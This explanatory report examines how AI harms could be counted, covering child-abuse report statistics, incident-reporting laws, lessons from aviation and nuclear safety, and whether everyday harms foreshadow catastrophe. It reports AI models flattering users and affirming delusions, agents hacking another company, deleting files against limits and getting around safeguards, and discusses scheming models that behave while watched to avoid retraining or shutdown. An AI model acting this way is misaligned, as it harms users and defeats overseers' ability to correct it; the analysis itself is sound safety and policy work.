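Two American counts of AI-related child abuse material for 2025 differ by a factor of thousands. The FBI received 214 complaints it labelled as both AI-related and crimes against children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit to which technology companies must report such material, received more than a million reports connected to AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023.

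Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the million reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected for training AI models and found matches with known abuse images. Those images are evidence of real crimes, but AI hadn't made them, and they don't show that people used AI to commit the crimes. Amazon's decision to scan its data therefore accounted for most of the apparent fifteenfold rise in reports.

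The number of reports differs from the number of images, offenders or children. One report can contain many files, and several companies can report the same picture. Nobody can complain to the FBI as the victim of an image of a child who doesn't exist, and a real child whose face was put on an invented body may never find out. A more useful statistic would separate newly generated images from old ones found in training data, and images of identifiable children from the rest.

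The FBI's 214 complaints involved losses of $9,866 in total. Anyone who ranked AI crimes by money would put them near the bottom.

### Conversations that may weaken judgement

Chatbot companies can look for harms that users don't notice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for three risks: that a user would come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to Claude, or let it make personal decisions for them. A smaller model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the others on four levels from none to severe.

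About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false beliefs. In some of these, Claude agreed at length that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with that risk daily.

Most of the study measures risk, as OpenAI's figures on distressed users do. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). They think these figures are probably minimums, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

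That is plausible, but errors by the rating model could make the figures too high or too low. In a test against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" would count as matching "severe". The model also had access to only one conversation at a time, which often didn't show what the user had believed beforehand.

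Risky conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the data cover only conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed. The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall even if the advice on relationships stayed the same.

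Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A system that relied on complaints would therefore miss much of this harm and might record it as satisfaction.

Anthropic has measured part of what air pollution researchers would call the exposure. Nobody has yet measured the dose-response relation, such as how much one of these conversations raises the chance that a person breaks with their family or loses money. It is also unclear what to compare these conversations with, because a friend or an online forum might have agreed with the user too.

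### Named victims and estimated ones

Estimates like these have a political weakness because people may care less about a calculated toll than about a named person. In a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people who read about a hungry seven-year-old called Rokia gave an average of $2.38 to charity, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. The effect did not appear in a 2023 replication, and it was small in an earlier review of many such experiments.

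In politics, one named victim can draw more attention than a statistic. British officials had already estimated that air pollution killed 28,000 to 36,000 people a year when a London coroner ruled in 2020 that it had contributed to the death of nine-year-old Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah. Campaigners named their proposed clean air law after her. The lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine have drawn far more attention to chatbots than any percentage has.

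Estimates are also easier to dispute. A company that wanted to play down AI's effect on young workers could quote the census survey's 2.2 points, and a campaigner could quote the 19%, both from the same paper.

American regulators have acted on estimated deaths from air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied heavily on the Six Cities study and a larger one when it first limited fine particles in 1997. The limit survived a legal challenge that went to the Supreme Court. The law required the agency to protect public health with a margin of safety, so it didn't have to identify anyone the particles had killed.

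The EPA estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act prevented 160,000 early deaths in 2010. Nobody can name the people a rule has saved, so a regulator that accepted only named victims as evidence could never show that its rules worked. It would also learn little from them about how strict a limit should be, because that depends on how much harm each additional dose does.

But a government can stop using an estimate more easily than it could stop counting people who had died in crashes. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles because the figures were too uncertain.

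Access to the data helped settle the scientific argument. Industry groups had demanded the Six Cities records, which Harvard had promised to keep confidential. Harvard gave the records to the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded by both the EPA and the car industry. The institute's analysts reran the study and confirmed its main results in 2000. Estimates of AI harm don't yet get that kind of check. The Stanford researchers publish monthly results by occupation and will share their code, but the payroll company's records and Anthropic's conversations are private.

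## Who would have to report AI harms, and what does the law require?

The companies that sell AI own most of the records that could show how much harm it does. NHTSA doesn't depend on carmakers for records of fatal crashes, because the police and other officials already record almost every one. For AI, somebody outside the companies would have to record the harms, or a law would have to make the companies do it.

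### Who would know about a death

Suppose a man dies by suicide after weeks of conversations with a companion app. The app's operator has every message, but its only sign of his death is that he stopped logging in. If another company developed the underlying model, that company may process the conversations without learning whose they were.

When someone dies by suicide, the coroner knows who died and how, but seldom checks the person's chatbot conversations. A hospital that treated the person after an earlier attempt could have asked about chatbot use, but staff rarely do. The family may find the conversations months later, and journalists usually learn of the case only from the family or a court.

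The operator and the coroner therefore have no reason to contact each other, although one has the record of the conversation and the other has the record of the death. State employees solve a similar problem for NHTSA by collecting documents from several offices. An equivalent system for chatbots would need the legal power to ask a private company whether a dead person had an account.

Who is likely to discover a harm depends on the kind of harm. A business may know at once that its AI agent has deleted its files, but only the seller of a hiring program, or an employer with enough applicants, could easily discover that the program is biased. Companies also can't rely on automatic monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not software, reported 38% of incidents.

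Users mostly complain to whoever sold them the product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. AI companies are thus well placed to collect reports, but few seem to publish them regularly. A research group found that only three of 13 companies regularly produced incident reports, according to Mountain View Voice.

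A reporting system can capture nearly all incidents when several groups report. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received reports of 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

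### Five reporting duties

Several laws now require companies to report something about AI harm, or soon will.

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Applies from | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 | Yes |
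| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | January 2026 | Yes, except for some deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents as SB 53 | 72 hours | January 2027 | Yes, with the same exception |
| California, SB 243 | How often companion chatbots referred users to crisis services | Once a year | July 2027 | No |

None of these laws required anyone to publish a total by December 2026.

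### Europe's postponed rule

The European Union's *Article 73* sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", such as an unlawful practice that harms people in several countries. It has ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

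These limits run from the day the company learns of the incident. It must report sooner if it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have done so. For a death, it only has to suspect that its system was the cause. This lower bar makes sense because the cause of a particular death may never be proved. The company can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

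Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, along with safety components of regulated products. Companionship isn't on the list, so Article 73 probably wouldn't have required anyone to report most of the deaths in the chatbot lawsuits.

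The duty was supposed to begin for most of these systems on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force and postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for components of regulated products. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that weren't ready.

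Even after those dates, a count of Article 73 reports would have gaps. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so reports could rise because companies replaced old products. Makers of medical devices will report deaths under the existing device rules and use Article 73 only for breaches of rights. A patient who died because of a faulty diagnostic program could therefore be missing from the AI total. National authorities must pass reports to the European Commission, which could add them up, but Article 73 doesn't require it to publish a total.

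A separate European rule, already in force, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Of the European rules, this one is the most likely to cover a death linked to ChatGPT today, because it depends on the model rather than on what the customer uses it for. Again, developers have to inform officials but not the public.

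### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train the most powerful models. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
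- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The California Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Press reports and lawsuits describe at least 42 deaths in which a chatbot played some part, but no single event killed more than eight people, so probably none would count under SB 53.

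The law also didn't cover an event much closer to its purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said this didn't meet the reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt, so the deception rule was the most likely to apply, but it covers deceiving the developer, not attacking another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

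Developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must instead tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Under the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, the Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

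Each year, starting on 1 January 2027, the Office must give the governor and legislature a report with "anonymized and aggregated" information on the incidents it has reviewed. California's public register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no earlier report. The first report could list zero incidents, which would mean only that nothing had crossed a very high threshold. If it lists two or three, anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies train the models the law covers, and officials may therefore say very little about what happened.

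New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition. Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A shared definition makes figures from different states easier to compare, but they become harder to add because the same incident may be reported in more than one state. If New York and California each published two anonymous incidents, nobody outside government could tell whether any had been counted twice.

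### Counting referrals to crisis lines

Under California's SB 243, passed in 2025, operators of companion chatbots have needed a procedure since January 2026 for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The Office must post the data on its website.

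This is the only one of the five duties designed to give the public a regular number about an ordinary consumer product. The number is a count of referrals, which are precautions rather than harms, so an app that ignored every mention of suicide would report zero. Referrals could rise because more users are in distress, because the app has more users, or because the chatbot has become better at noticing distress.

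The referral count would be more useful if operators also reported how many users expressed suicidal thoughts and how many people used the app. Suppose one app referred 900 of the 1,000 users who expressed such thoughts, and another referred 900 of 9,000. Both would publish the same count, although the first referred 90% of those users and the second only 10%. Even these figures wouldn't show which app was more dangerous, because the law doesn't require operators to report deaths.

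### What aviation keeps separate

Legislators who want something better can copy from industries that have collected reports for decades. Wei and Heim studied nine of them, and describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- whether it is meant for learning or for holding companies responsible
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how close to actual harm an event must come
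- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

The purpose of a reporting system largely determines how it should work. Holding companies responsible requires compulsory reports, named products and a regulator that can impose penalties. Learning from mistakes requires people to admit them, which they are less likely to do if it could lead to a fine. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both purposes.

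Aviation has separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can describe their mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs ASRS and removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use them to punish anyone. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975.

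Near misses are worth collecting because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But pilots choose whether to report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), so the number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is. A rise may mean only that more pilots trust the system.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI called for similar reporting in 2026, but AI companies might not take part. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Wei and Heim note that AI companies compete fiercely and reveal little about their models. AI companies also have almost no labour unions, and unions helped the FAA run some of its other voluntary programmes.

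### Medicine, mixed systems and security

The US National AI Advisory Committee proposed "adverse event" reporting for AI in 2023, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's system. Reporting to that system is mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for doctors and patients. One analysis estimated that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in its central database. An AI version that relied on voluntary reports might therefore receive only a small fraction of what a mandatory one would.

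Dixon and Frase, two researchers at Georgetown's CSET, propose combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people in the industry, and reports from citizens, all on the same standard form. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the proposal would require companies to report every incident and near miss, however minor. That would avoid the problem with SB 53, which sets a threshold that almost nothing crosses, but officials could receive more reports than they could read.

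Only the compulsory stream of the three could become a casualty statistic, because the other two depend on who chooses to report. Those two could show what companies had left out. A person harmed by AI shouldn't have to work out which agency is responsible. In the United States, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements between them. Reporting is simpler for chemical spills and railway accidents, because one national centre takes the report and forwards it to the right agency.

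McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, advises starting with security incidents, such as break-ins and stolen data. This is practical because companies already have staff and procedures for handling them. Security flaws can also often be patched, while a chatbot gives bad advice with some probability and may repeat it in another conversation. But a series that began with security would leave out suicides and wrongful arrests. Some security reports would also have to stay secret for a time so that criminals couldn't copy the attack.

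### Honest companies look worse

Companies have a reason to report as little as they can. Suppose two chatbots each contribute to 100 deaths a year. One company investigates every complaint and reports 80 of the deaths, while the other investigates few complaints and reports 10. The second company would appear eight times safer in a public table.

The usual remedy is a penalty for failing to report, which works only if somebody can discover the failure, as employees sometimes can. Because SB 53's reporting duties are binding, a worker who reveals that a company broke them may qualify for legal protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of workers the law protects.

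A second, independent list would be a stronger check. Suppose companies report 60 deaths in a year, coroners identify 40, and 20 deaths are on both lists. The companies reported half of the deaths that coroners found. If they also reported half of all deaths, the true total is 120, which is 40 more than the 80 on at least one list. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a death more likely to be on the other. Deaths that make the news would probably be on both, so the true total would be higher than 120.

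Regulators can also have a motive to keep the count low. If an agency's job is to prevent AI harm, a rising number of reports may look like a failure by the agency. Wei and Heim mention this as a reason to let a non-regulator collect the reports, as the FAA did with NASA.

### Lawsuits and trade secrets

Some firms keep fewer records of harm because those records can become evidence in a lawsuit, which makes even their compulsory reports less informative. The European Commission tries to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court may still ask to see it.

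Lawmakers could go further and keep the reports out of court. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. But that protection would disadvantage people like the Raines and Megan Garcia, whose cases depend on what the companies knew. A reasonable compromise might protect a company's analysis of what went wrong but not the chat logs or the fact that someone died.

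SB 53 already puts companies' secrecy ahead of the public's need for information. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request, and even legislators' copies may have passages blacked out as trade secrets. The annual summary meant to make up for this gives only an anonymous total, which can't help anyone choose between two chatbots or show a regulator which one to investigate. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law, that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

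Counting AI harms by product needn't reveal how a model works. FARS records the make and model of each vehicle in a fatal crash without publishing engine designs. An AI agency could likewise publish the product's name, the type of harm and the number of people affected, while withholding technical details and victims' identities.

### When the count becomes a target

When a regulator judges companies by a number, companies have a reason to improve the number instead of the product, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, some American states excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, on the grounds that a thief couldn't read it. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

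Carmakers exploited vague rules in a similar way. When NHTSA asked for documents about safety defects without specifying which ones, manufacturers denied that there were defects or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the fault it had denied.

The AI laws give companies considerable discretion over the numbers they report. A developer could leave out an incident by deciding that a model's deception didn't "materially" increase catastrophic risk, or that a death wasn't "reasonably likely" to have a link to its chatbot. If a regulator praised high numbers of crisis referrals, a companion app company could raise its count by showing the crisis line to everyone who mentioned feeling tired.

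Clear examples of what counts would help, as would audits of the cases that companies decided not to report. The most reliable protection is to start with an event that somebody else records, such as a suicide, because a chatbot company can't alter the death certificate even if it disputes that its product caused the death. The law could require the company to say whether each person on a coroner's list had used its chatbot in the month before they died, and for how many hours. The company would have to answer from its logs, and an auditor could check the answer.

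## Would a count of everyday harms rise before a catastrophe?

The deaths, frauds and wrongful arrests that a reporting law could count mostly affect a few people at a time. Some people worry more about a catastrophe in which misaligned AI systems escape human control and kill a great many people at once. A count of everyday harms would be far more valuable if it also gave warning of such a catastrophe.

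The argument for expecting a rise is that small accidents have the same causes as large ones and are much more common. If those causes get worse, the number of small accidents should rise before a large one happens.

### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, gave this idea its best-known form in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw these as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the proportions were fixed, a factory that halved its 330 accidents a year could expect a major injury every two years instead of every year.

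Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety specialist Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich revised it in later editions of his book without explaining why, and that the original files no longer exist. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) urges safety professionals to give up the belief that reducing accidents reduces serious injuries in proportion. Safety+Health also quotes a defender of Heinrich, who says the theory was "never meant to be statistical data". That may be fair to Heinrich, but it means a regulator can't use the ratio to predict disasters.

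Even with better data, a steady ratio of minor to serious accidents wouldn't show that preventing the minor ones prevents the serious ones. A factory might have 300 cut fingers for every boiler explosion, year after year, but giving everyone gloves would prevent only the cuts. In the United States, the overall rate of workplace incidents fell considerably in the years before 2014, while the rate of deaths stayed roughly flat. Employers may have become less likely to report minor injuries, but the figures are still hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of minor injuries to deaths.

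The triangle makes more sense for accidents of the same kind. Most people who fall off a particular ladder get a bruise, and a few break their necks. A rise in bruises from that ladder is a good reason to replace it before somebody dies.

### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting part of BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas. A drain valve stayed closed for more than three hours while a tower filled with flammable liquid. A faulty instrument showed the level below nine feet and falling when it was actually rising to 158 feet. The liquid overflowed through a drum that vented into the open air, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

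BP paid for an independent review chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, found that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. Injury rates at its American refineries had improved, and BP wrongly took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". A refinery can lower its injury rate by preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents without repairing faulty gauges on its towers.

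Other records did contain warnings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that flammable vapour had escaped from the same drum in eight earlier incidents, and the refinery had investigated only three of them. Almost every start-up since 2000 had involved abnormal liquid levels and pressures, and BP had investigated none of them. A safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

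The refinery's death count was worrying too. Accidents there had killed 23 workers in the previous thirty years, including three in 2004. So Texas City shows only that minor injuries were the wrong casualties to watch, not that casualty counts are useless as warnings. But a site that averages less than one death a year has too few deaths to reveal a trend, and BP could not have learned which tower to worry about even from three deaths in one year.

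The Baker panel recommended that BP track both lagging indicators, which record past failures, and leading indicators, which describe the condition of the safeguards. The American Petroleum Institute (API) later published a four-tier standard for the whole industry.

| Tier | What companies count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most serious releases of material or energy | A leak that causes a major fire |
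| 2 | Less serious releases | A smaller leak that workers contain |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve has to open |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Inspections are overdue |

API's *Recommended Practice 754* describes Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for nationwide public reporting, and Tiers 3 and 4 as meant for use within individual facilities. Outsiders therefore see counts of leaks but not of overdue inspections, which could give an earlier warning.

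### How close each event came to disaster

Nuclear regulators do something more ambitious than counting leaks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the chance that each event could have led to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. A precursor is an event or condition that makes a later, larger accident more likely and that people can observe beforehand. The expected number of disasters from one kind of precursor is:

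expected disasters per year = events per year × chance that one such event ends in disaster

The last term is a conditional probability, the chance that the other safeguards would also have failed, given that the event happened. To estimate it, analysts start with what failed and work through a diagram of the remaining safeguards, multiplying the chances that each would fail too.

In a simplified example with invented probabilities, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 50. If both fail, the operators fail to restore power in time once in 100 cases.

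1/50 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 4 in a million

If one generator was out for repairs, the chance of disaster was 1/50 × 1/100, or 200 in a million. Disaster was 50 times more likely in the second storm than in the first, but the casualty count would be zero for both because neither ended in disaster.

If storms of the first kind happen five times a year across the country, they should cause core damage about once in 50,000 years. If the more dangerous kind happens only once in five years, it should cause core damage about once in 25,000 years, so the rarer kind contributes twice as much risk.

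According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least one in a million. It is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. The threshold can be higher for events that only shut a reactor down, so that analysts don't spend time on routine shutdowns.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that the number of precursors can be a poor guide to risk. American plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each carried more than 60 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

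The most alarming precursors hurt few people or none. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama killed nobody. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later put the chance of core damage at 39% if another fire disabled as much equipment. The latest significant precursor in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) is from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have a badly damaged reactor lid and several other faults. The NRC put the chance of core damage there at six in 1,000.

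Precursors help only if somebody studies them in time. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months later much the same sequence melted about half of a reactor core at Three Mile Island. An expert committee had recommended systematic analysis of precursors in 1978, but the NRC set up its programme only after the accident (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

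The programme's early results also show why the second term matters. From the precursors of 1969 to 1979, analysts estimated that each reactor had a 23 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage a year. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to 1.6 in 10,000. Precursors were at least as frequent in those two years, so a count of them alone would not have shown the improvement. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra safeguards and failures that were less likely to occur together.

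### The number nobody has for AI

For AI, a regulator could in principle count events such as an agent getting around a safeguard. Estimating the chance that such an event ends in catastrophe is harder. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered splitting loss of control into steps and giving each a probability. They concluded that this method fails at every stage, because there is no established list of steps, no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, and tests of whether models are inclined to misbehave are too immature to produce reliable numbers.

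The same count of incidents can be consistent with very different risks of catastrophe. Suppose a regulator records 20 events a year in which an agent gets around a safeguard. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to catastrophe, we should expect one catastrophe every 50,000 years. If the chance is one in 1,000, we should expect one every 50 years.

Nuclear analysts also began with crude models. Sattison describes early diagrams that covered only four kinds of starting event and treated very different plants alike. AI researchers could begin crudely too, perhaps by recording how many safeguards remained when an event ended. But the nuclear analysts knew how a reactor overheats and had records of how often pumps and generators failed. Federal law also required plants to report their failures, and inspectors stationed at every plant could catch a plant that didn't.

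Multiplying probabilities is also less reliable for AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Unlike the storm in the generator example, an adversarial system could wait until two safeguards were down at once. If it had found a way past one monitor, the same trick might well work on the next. Three safeguards that each fail one time in 100 would then be much more likely to fail together than the one-in-a-million chance that multiplying suggests.

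### When one event outweighs all the others

Road deaths are predictable because they are the sum of many small, mostly independent events. A drunk driver in Ohio doesn't make a crash in Texas more likely, and even the worst bus crash kills only a few dozen people. In a total of 36,640 deaths, chance alone typically accounts for a change of about 200, or half a percent. Last year's number is therefore a good guess at this year's, unless something like a pandemic changes how everybody drives.

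Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Whether the past average is a fair guide to future losses depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get bigger. If accidents that kill ten times as many people are 100 times as rare, large ones add little to the expected toll and the past average is a fair guide. If they are only five times as rare, every tenfold increase in size doubles the contribution to the expected toll, and most of that toll may come from events bigger than any on record.

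A hypothetical technology kills 100 people a year in small accidents and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million. Its expected toll is 1,100 deaths a year, but there is a 95% chance that 50 years will pass without the disaster. A regulator who averaged those 50 years would report about 100 deaths a year, less than a tenth of the expected toll.

The count can even fall while the expected harm rises. If a new version of the technology halved the everyday deaths but doubled the chance of disaster, the regulator would see deaths fall from 100 to 50 while the expected toll rose from 1,100 to 2,050. Something similar could happen with agents. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, so companies give it more access to their systems, and a serious failure could then do far more damage.

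Nobody knows whether AI harms follow this pattern. About 42 deaths have reportedly been linked to chatbots, and the largest single event killed eight people. That is too few deaths to rule out a heavy tail, which the first 50 years in the example couldn't rule out either.

### Which harms share a cause with catastrophe?

Everyday harms can warn of a catastrophe only if the two share a cause. One way to check is to ask whether the same fix would reduce both. Replacing a faulty ladder would reduce both minor falls and broken necks, but new gloves would reduce hand injuries without making a boiler explosion less likely. The answers for AI are more speculative, but they clearly differ from one harm to another.

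| Everyday harm | Probable cause | Would the repair also make catastrophic misalignment less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | Training rewarded replies that users liked | Perhaps, if the repair is a better way to train models |
| A chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose | It lacked medical knowledge | Probably not |
| A criminal clones a voice | The software did what the criminal wanted | No |
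| An agent deletes files it was told to leave alone | It misunderstood, or it ignored a limit | Only if it ignored the limit |

The delusion case is the most interesting because a death that followed months of flattery could be evidence of a problem that also matters for catastrophe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the flattery. The company had rewarded approval, which was easy to measure, and the model learned to get more of it through flattery that the company hadn't wanted. If developers train a far more capable system to earn its supervisors' approval, the system might similarly learn to hide its mistakes from them.

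But a company could reduce those deaths without solving that problem. It could add a filter that detects talk of suicide and shows a crisis line number, and leave the training method unchanged. The death count would fall, but it would no longer be much evidence of the danger from more capable systems.

Company conduct may be a more dependable link between everyday harms and a catastrophe. If a company releases a chatbot before testing it properly, or overlooks warnings from its staff, it may do the same with a more dangerous system. Investigators at Texas City found similar causes, including cost-cutting and years of disregarded audits. Lawsuits over chatbot deaths could reveal how AI companies make such decisions. However, a court would examine decisions about a consumer product, and a different team might be responsible for the agents that work inside the company.

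The danger from an AI system also depends on its access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, propose managing the risk of losing control of AI by looking at where a system works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. A companion app may talk to millions of vulnerable people but can do little else, while an agent that helps build the next AI model can change the company's code even if it talks to only a few engineers. Counting the people the app harms would reveal almost nothing about what the agent could do.

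Stix and colleagues also argue that a catastrophe might not require misalignment, because an ordinary malfunction could trigger one once AI systems have enough access. If so, everyday errors are more useful as warnings than they would be if only hidden aims could cause a catastrophe. The researchers sort losses of control into three degrees, from "deviations", which are fairly easy to contain, to human extinction. This scale doesn't show that small events lead to large ones, so it doesn't justify treating deviations as the base of a new triangle.

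### A system that behaves while people watch

Unlike a gauge, a scheming AI system, which pursues misaligned aims covertly, might behave better when it is being inspected. It would have good reason to avoid harming anyone until it could succeed, because an early incident could lead its developers to retrain it or shut it down.

A clean record could then be worse than uninformative. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is scheming. A scheming model would certainly get through its first year without a serious incident, while a well-meaning but clumsy model would have a 50% chance of doing so. After a clean year, the chance that the model is scheming is:

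(0.05 × 1) ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 9.5%

The chance has nearly doubled because many of the clumsy models would have had an incident by then.

This result depends on schemers never slipping up. If a scheming model had only a 10% chance of a clean year, the same calculation would give about 1%, and the clean record would be reassuring. Early schemers may well be bad at hiding, and researchers have already observed some misaligned behaviour in agents. Recorded incidents could therefore rise while models can misbehave but not hide it, then fall as they get better at hiding it. A regulator who saw only the fall couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or more deceptive.

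Developers could accidentally make this worse. If they correct every bad action they notice, a model may learn to stop taking such actions or to take them where nobody is looking, and the incident count would fall in either case.

### Is a casualty count a distraction?

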